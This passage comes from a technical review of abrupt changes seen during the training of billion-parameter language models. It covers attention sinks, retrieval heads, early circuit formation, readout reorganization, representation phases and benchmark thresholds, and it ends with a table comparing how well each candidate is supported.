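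## Other abrupt changes reported in models of one billion parameters and more

The induction transition can only be the largest of many stages if large models also go through others. Researchers have reported several candidates in models with a billion parameters or more, but they use "abrupt" and "phase transition" for very different things. Four questions make the reports easier to compare:

1. Is the change fast compared with the spacing of the checkpoints?
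2. Does it show in independent measures?
3. Does it recur in other training runs and at other model sizes?
4. Could the learning-rate schedule or the scoring method produce it?

### Attention sinks

The largest reported jump is in the number of attention sinks, the heads that attend mainly to the first token. Because attention weights sum to one, a head must attend to something even when no token is relevant. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes sinks as acting much like a bias in the keys, storing surplus attention without contributing to the values the head adds up. Sinks appear only after a model has trained effectively on enough data.

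In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu counted the sinks at each checkpoint of the three models whose induction heads he studied. The table shows the sinks as a share of all heads.

| Training tokens | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 billion | 0% | 0% | – |
| 6 billion | 11% | – | – |
| 20–23 billion | 30% | 0% | 4% |
| 52 billion | – | 0% | – |
| 80 billion | 46% | – | – |
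| 104–117 billion | – | 7% | 42% |
| 264 billion | – | 70% | – |
| 300–419 billion | 58% | – | 51% |
| 838 billion | – | – | 70% |
| 3,048–5,117 billion | – | 81% | 76% |

Xu calls the rise in sinks a sharp phase transition in OLMo 1B and gradual in OLMoE and Pythia 1B. But OLMo 1B gained sinks no faster per token than the other two. It gained 63 percentage points over 147 billion tokens, or about 0.43 points per billion. OLMoE gained about 0.46 points per billion between its first checkpoint and 104 billion tokens, and Pythia 1B gained about 2 points per billion between 1 and 6 billion tokens. The OLMo 1B rise looks steeper partly because it came later in training and the checkpoints are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

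The OLMo 1B rise is still unusual. Nearly all of it happened between two checkpoints, whereas the other models rose quickly at first and then slowly for a long time. The number of layers containing any sinks also grew from 3 of 16 at 117 billion tokens to 14 at 264 billion. In OLMoE, by contrast, the third layer gained its first sink only after about 2.5 trillion tokens, more than a hundred times as many as the middle layers needed.

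The data cannot show whether the OLMo 1B rise took all 147 billion tokens or only a small part of them. The full interval is about 140 times as long as the one in which Pythia 1B formed its first strong induction heads.

The counting rule could also make the curve steeper. A head counts as a sink if it attends to the first token at least 30 times as much as to an average other position. In the 256-token test sequences, that threshold is about 10% of the head's attention. If many heads slowly increased their share from 8% to 12% at the same time, the count would jump even though no single head had changed much.

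A continuous measure avoids this problem, but the available example comes from a smaller model. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) followed a model with the architecture of Pythia 410M. Average attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and later layers, and that token's residual-stream vector became unusually large compared with those of other tokens. Both effects were much weaker in a second model with an added gate that can reduce the output of attention.

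All three billion-parameter models form sinks, but the shape of the change differs between them. Xu attributes the difference between the OLMo models to architecture because, Xu says, both trained on a dataset called DCLM. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) treats Dolma as the training data of OLMo 1B, although the paper may have studied a different release. If the training data differed, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of architecture. The comparison also relies on only one run of each model.

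The learning-rate warm-up is unlikely to have caused the OLMo 1B jump, which began no earlier than 52 billion tokens into training, long after any ordinary warm-up. Xu found no head that stopped being a sink in any of the three models, whereas several early induction heads stopped acting as induction heads. The growth of sinks is therefore real and lasting, but the evidence that it can be abrupt comes from one interval in one run.

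### A late rise in retrieval heads

Retrieval heads copy specific information from far back in the context. To find them, *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) placed a sentence containing a random passphrase in a long passage from a book and asked the model for the passphrase. A head counted as a retrieval head if its strongest attention fell on that sentence in more than 10% of the tests. Unlike an induction head, a retrieval head did not have to match a repeated token.

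Bayram applied this test to 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, spaced about 84 billion tokens apart. About 100 of the model's 1,024 heads were retrieval heads until it had seen 2 trillion tokens. The number then rose about 3.5-fold and mostly stayed between 300 and 449. The rise has more than twenty checkpoints before it and about twenty after it, which makes it the best-sampled candidate for an abrupt change late in training.

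However, using the same 10% threshold, Bayram found only 81 to 95 retrieval heads in the finished model, fewer than before the supposed rise. If this count and the one from the last checkpoint in the series are both right, the model must have lost more than two-thirds of its retrieval heads after that checkpoint.

That is possible, because OLMo 2 models go through a further training stage after the main one, and all 45 checkpoints come from the main stage. But it would mean that a fairly short final stage undid the whole change. Different test settings could also explain the mismatch. The count depends on the text length and the threshold, although it varied only modestly in the other experiments. Bayram lists the settings used for those experiments but not for the checkpoint series, and does not explain the mismatch.

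The checkpoint at update 700,000 adds to the doubt, because the count fell to 112 there and then returned to its higher level. Bayram treats this as a temporary dip and dates the rise with a method that ignores it. But most of these heads probably would not disappear and re-form within 40,000 updates. The counts at the dip, at the early checkpoints and in the finished model are all roughly 100, so the higher counts may partly reflect a change in the measurement or many heads close to the threshold.

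A second measure, the average size of the weights that form the heads' queries, fell as the count rose over the same period, with a correlation of −0.75. This measure comes from the weights rather than the attention test, but two quantities that both drift during a single run can easily be correlated. Bayram draws no conclusion about which changed first.

Switching off 87 of the heads found in the finished model reduced its success at recalling the passphrase from 100% to zero, while switching off 87 random heads had no effect. Without the same recall score at each checkpoint, we can't tell whether the model became better at retrieval after 2 trillion tokens. Gao and Gao found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model could already retrieve labels by class at 630 billion tokens, so at least one kind of retrieval came earlier.

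Bayram describes the rise as an observation about a single run and does not claim a formal phase transition. Until someone explains the mismatch with the finished model, the rise is weak evidence even for a change in the number of heads.

### Changes close to the induction transition

Several other possible abrupt changes occur within the first 10 billion tokens. They are less direct evidence about whether such changes occur throughout training, because some may be parts or consequences of the induction transition.

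Name-mover heads are the best example. In the Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues studied, these heads developed between about 2 and 8 billion tokens, a range with only about four public checkpoints. Those checkpoints show that the change came early, but they are too few to show how sudden it was. The models learned the indirect-object task, which depends on these heads, at the same time or just afterwards.

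The formation of name-mover heads could be a smaller transition that follows from the larger one. These heads become more useful once the earlier parts of their circuit exist, and those parts can include induction heads. Name-mover heads could therefore develop along an S-curve that starts slightly later.

Successor heads formed alongside the induction heads. Their combined score later fell, but the models did not get worse at the greater-than task, which these heads support. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may be contributing, each with a larger effect. Copy-suppression heads varied between models in how quickly they formed and how strong they became.

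The circuit search could make gradual growth look sudden, as it could for the induction heads in the same study. The result recurs across model sizes, although all the Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order.

Grammar also improves early. Bayazit and colleagues tested whether models preferred a verb that agreed with its subject, as in "the keys are" rather than "the keys is". Pythia 1B went from about 50% correct (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. The change is large but not especially sharp, since it spans a thirtyfold increase in training and several public checkpoints. The model learned some simpler cases by 1 billion tokens and harder ones, with a distracting clause between subject and verb, by 4 billion.

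The other two models in the study changed at different points in training. OLMo 1B improved at its 2-billion-token checkpoint, shifted again at 4 billion and settled near 33 billion. BLOOM 1B, a multilingual model, improved at 6 billion tokens and leveled off after 55 billion. The size of its improvement at 6 billion varied by language.

Bayazit and colleagues then used crosscoders to see what had changed inside the models. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary of features (recurring directions in the hidden states) for several checkpoints, so researchers can follow a feature across them. The team estimated how much each feature helped the model choose the right verb at each checkpoint.

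In Pythia 1B, some of the most important features after 1 billion tokens of training responded to word fragments such as "-ists". At 4 billion tokens, one of the important features responded to plural nouns for people, such as "students". Features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs became important later, by 286 billion tokens. This suggests that the model progressed from word fragments to more abstract categories.

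The study does not establish that these features appeared suddenly. Each crosscoder compared only two or three checkpoints, and the researchers picked them because accuracy or hidden states had changed between them. The hidden states of OLMo 1B also kept changing up to 3 trillion tokens, long after its accuracy had leveled off.

Accuracy can also jump at a different point in training from when the information in a model's hidden states changes. The readout, the matrix that turns the final hidden state into a score for every token, starts out random and must also be learned. *Learning to Read Out* compared the information in the hidden states with what the model's own readout could express.

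By update 512 in the training of Pythia 6.9B, a simple classifier could tell from the hidden states whether the subject was singular or plural with near-perfect accuracy, but the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. A later jump in verb accuracy would therefore partly reflect a change in how the model expresses information it already represented.

The readout may also change abruptly. *Learning to Read Out* combined six measures of how the readout's features grow, shrink and turn into one score. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, this score peaked between about 512 and 1,600 updates, or 1.1 and 3.4 billion tokens. This range includes the interval in which Pythia 1B formed its first strong induction heads.

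The researchers tested whether the measures coincided by chance by shifting each one in time independently and recalculating the combined score. The real peak stood out clearly at 160 million and 1 billion parameters (*p* = 0.005 for both) and less clearly at 6.9 billion (*p* = 0.04). Over the same period in the smallest model, readout weights for related words, such as the names of animals, became easier to tell apart from the rest.

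The result is less clear outside Pythia. In OLMo-2-7B, the peak came between updates 9,000 and 28,000, but it was not statistically distinguishable from chance (*p* = 0.12), and the readout grew more gradually. The Pythia window also includes the end of the learning-rate warm-up, and the study tested a shorter warm-up only in a 31-million-parameter model.

A readout that improves at the same time could explain part of the induction transition, but not all of it. The in-context learning score and the loss both depend on the readout, but prefix-matching scores are computed directly from attention. The one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues also had to learn a readout, and they showed no jump.

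All these early changes can be compared with one in a smaller model. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* studied versions of BERT with about 110 million parameters. During a short period, some heads began to attend between words linked by a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object, a pattern the researchers call syntactic attention structure. The loss fell steeply in the same period, and scores on grammar tests rose soon afterwards. When the researchers penalized the pattern during training, the models did not develop the same grammatical ability.

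The BERT case combines evidence from attention, loss and behavior with an intervention. Apart from induction, no candidate abrupt change in billion-parameter models has comparable support. BERT also uses the text on both sides of a missing word, so a model that predicts the next word may not develop grammar in the same way. The subject–verb results for Pythia 1B suggest an early but more gradual change.

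### Phases in the representations

Other studies look for phases in the hidden states as a whole. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, collected the hidden state at the last token of thousands of texts and measured how many directions the variation among them used. Their main measure is the effective rank:

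$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the variance that lies along direction *i*. If 1,000 directions share the variance equally, the effective rank is 1,000. If one direction has half of it and the other 999 share the rest, the effective rank falls to about 63.

In OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with up to 12 billion, this number fell quickly, then rose two- to threefold, and later declined again. Li and colleagues treat these as three phases. The pattern also appeared in the middle layers and in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and it did not depend on the number or length of the texts. OLMo-2-7B showed signs of further rises and falls later in training.

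This is good evidence that the direction of change reverses, and the reversal has been found more widely than any of the attention-head results. But the boundaries, like those between the stages of the 3-million-parameter model, are turning points in a curve rather than jumps.

Li and colleagues' theory also points to a smooth process. They analyzed a very simple linear model trained with the same kind of loss as a language model. It went through all three phases under ordinary gradient descent if some tokens were much more common than others and the hidden state had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. The model first separated the common tokens, then became more confident about them, and finally fitted in the rare ones by reusing directions that were already strong. When they removed either condition, the final decline disappeared.

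The first phase coincides with the learning-rate warm-up, so the first strong induction heads in Pythia would form during this period. The study did not measure induction heads or test whether changing the warm-up in the large models moved the phase. The learning-rate schedule therefore remains a plausible cause of the initial fall, or at least of its timing.

Some behavioral evidence supports the change from the second phase to the third. Across the Pythia models, predictions matched word-sequence statistics from the training data most closely near the end of the second phase. At about the same time, accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, began to rise steeply. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved steadily through both phases.

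Li and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA depends more on long-range context, which the models learn mainly in the third phase. Scoring could also contribute to the difference between TriviaQA and SciQ, as in the apparent jumps Schaeffer and colleagues examined. A TriviaQA answer has to contain the right name or phrase, while a SciQ score can improve as soon as the model begins to favor the correct option from a list. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence linking the geometry to abilities is mostly correlational.

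In *Triple Phase Transitions*, Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025) compared language models with the human brain, using scans from six people who watched 8.3 hours of films and television. The researchers gave written descriptions of the scenes to several language models with about 7 billion parameters, then tested how well the models' internal activity predicted the brain activity recorded during those scenes. They did this for 18 to 28 checkpoints per model and also tracked scores on benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

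They describe three transitions:

| Training tokens | Match with brain activity | Benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 to 10 billion | Rises sharply | Rise sharply |
| About 10 to 300 billion | Falls | Stagnate |
| Beyond about 300 billion | Rises slightly | Rise sharply |

The pattern appeared in OLMo-2, an earlier OLMo model and the Japanese–English model LLM-jp, which differ in architecture and training data. It appeared only for languages that the model had learned well. The study does well on recurrence because the pattern appeared in several models, and on independent measures because brain activity is a different kind of evidence from benchmark scores.

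The two transitions are less convincing as examples of rapid change, since the first spans a tenfold increase in training and the second a thirtyfold increase. "Transition" is also an odd name for the second, which is mostly a long period of stagnation and gradual decline. Its most abrupt parts are the rises in benchmark scores at either end.

The first of these rises could largely be a scoring effect. The benchmarks count an answer only if it exactly matches the correct option, so a model that writes irrelevant text scores near zero. Once it starts naming one of the options, it can reach chance level without knowing any answers. Nakagi and colleagues interpret the rise as the point where models begin to follow the task's format. A scoring effect doesn't explain the simultaneous rise in the match with brain activity, which does not depend on the model's written answers.

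The evidence for the later rise is stronger, because beyond about 300 billion tokens the models' internal activity also became more closely related to which answers were right. The main results come from the layers that changed most between checkpoints, which could exaggerate the transitions, but neighboring layers showed similar patterns. The study therefore supports a real change in how 7-billion-parameter models handle these tasks, but it does not show that the change was brief.

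The first transition falls in the same range as the induction transition, and copying may help a model follow the format of the examples in its prompt. But Nakagi and colleagues did not measure induction heads, and most of the models have no public checkpoints before a billion tokens, so the timing alone is not enough to show that the two transitions are related.

### Benchmark scores that leave chance level

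The rise in MMLU scores resembles earlier results relating test scores to training loss. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on twelve tasks. According to the summary in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, scores on four of the tasks stayed near the level of guessing until the training loss fell below a certain value, and then improved sharply. The four were two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

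Models of different sizes generally performed alike at the same loss. Du and colleagues therefore proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with a higher training loss lack and models with a lower loss have. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes this definition.

The definition does not specify how long the change takes. After its early fall, the loss declines so slowly that a small decrease can take a large part of training. On the curve that Mircea and colleagues fitted to a 7-billion-parameter model, going from 2.2 to 2.1 nats would take about 2.4 times as much training. A score that rises steeply when plotted against loss could therefore rise gradually when plotted against time.

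Chance level also makes the start of an improvement look more abrupt. On a multiple-choice question, a model can give the right answer more and more probability without scoring higher, as long as it still prefers a wrong option. Du and colleagues also reported thresholds with continuous scores, so this effect cannot fully explain them. But they claim that abilities begin at similar losses, which is different from claiming that a model changes suddenly during training.

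Later work gives mixed support to that claim. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) used an artificial task in which a model must recognize and resume a sequence from earlier in its context. Larger models learned to do this after fewer training examples, but models of all sizes made the change at about the same loss, which was about 0.065 for one part of the task and slightly above 0.1 for another. This agrees with Du and colleagues, but a narrow task with a single kind of data is a favorable case because the loss measures progress on the same problem as the ability.

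In ordinary language models, the link seems weaker. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested how well a checkpoint's training loss predicts its success on reasoning and coding tasks. Training loss scored 0.58 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfectly separating successes from failures. A small network that took the model's internal activity as input scored 0.79.

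The two results can both be true. Loss may predict a model's average score on a benchmark but say little about which problems it can solve, and the later test seems to have included individual problems. Still, the later result is evidence against using loss as a general indicator of when particular abilities will appear.

Benchmark thresholds recur across three model sizes, and the models of Nakagi and colleagues show a similar delayed improvement on MMLU. These changes could reasonably mark later stages of learning, but there is no evidence here of a short transition inside the network at the same time, comparable to the formation of induction heads.

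### How the candidates compare

The table applies the four questions to these changes and to the induction transition. Its entries for induction cover only models with more than a billion parameters, except where smaller models help rule out a cause. The early candidates are hard to separate from induction because they occur in the same part of training, while the later ones are too slow or too poorly measured to count as discrete stages.

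| Change | Fast for the checkpoint spacing? | Independent measures? | Recurs across runs and sizes? | Could the schedule or metric produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction transition | Probably. In Pythia 1B, strong heads formed within about a billion tokens, with no checkpoint in between | Yes. Head scores, use of context and loss, but all three only in the original series | Yes for the heads, in several model families | Unlikely. One-layer models with the same warm-up showed no jump |
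| Attention sinks | Unclear. Most of the rise in OLMo 1B fell between two distant checkpoints | Partly. A second measure comes from a smaller model | The growth does, but the jump appears in one run | A threshold could sharpen it |
| Retrieval heads | Apparently, with many checkpoints on both sides | Weak. Query weights changed over the same period | Unknown. One run of one model | Quite possibly. The counts do not fit the finished model |
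| Name-mover and successor heads | Unclear. Few checkpoints cover the change | Partly. Task performance improved at about the same time | Yes, in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters | The circuit search could make them look sudden |
| Reorganization of the readout | Fairly. It covers about a threefold increase in training | Partly. Several measures, but all from the same weights | Yes in Pythia, but not clearly in OLMo 2 | Possibly. It overlaps with the end of warm-up |
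| Subject–verb agreement and crosscoder features | No. The rise in Pythia 1B took a thirtyfold increase in training | Yes. Accuracy and hidden states both changed | Yes, but at different times in three models | Partly. Accuracy also depends on the readout |
| Three geometric phases | No. The boundaries are turning points | Partly. Some changes in behavior coincide | Yes, in Pythia and OLMo 2 | The first phase coincides with warm-up |
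| Three brain-alignment transitions | No. They cover tenfold or larger increases in training | Yes. Brain activity, internal states and benchmarks | Yes, in several models of about 7 billion parameters | Partly. Exact-match scoring could produce the first benchmark rise |
| Benchmark scores leaving chance level | Unclear. They are sharp against loss, not necessarily against time | Partly. Internal states also changed in some models | Yes, in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | Partly. Chance level hides earlier progress |
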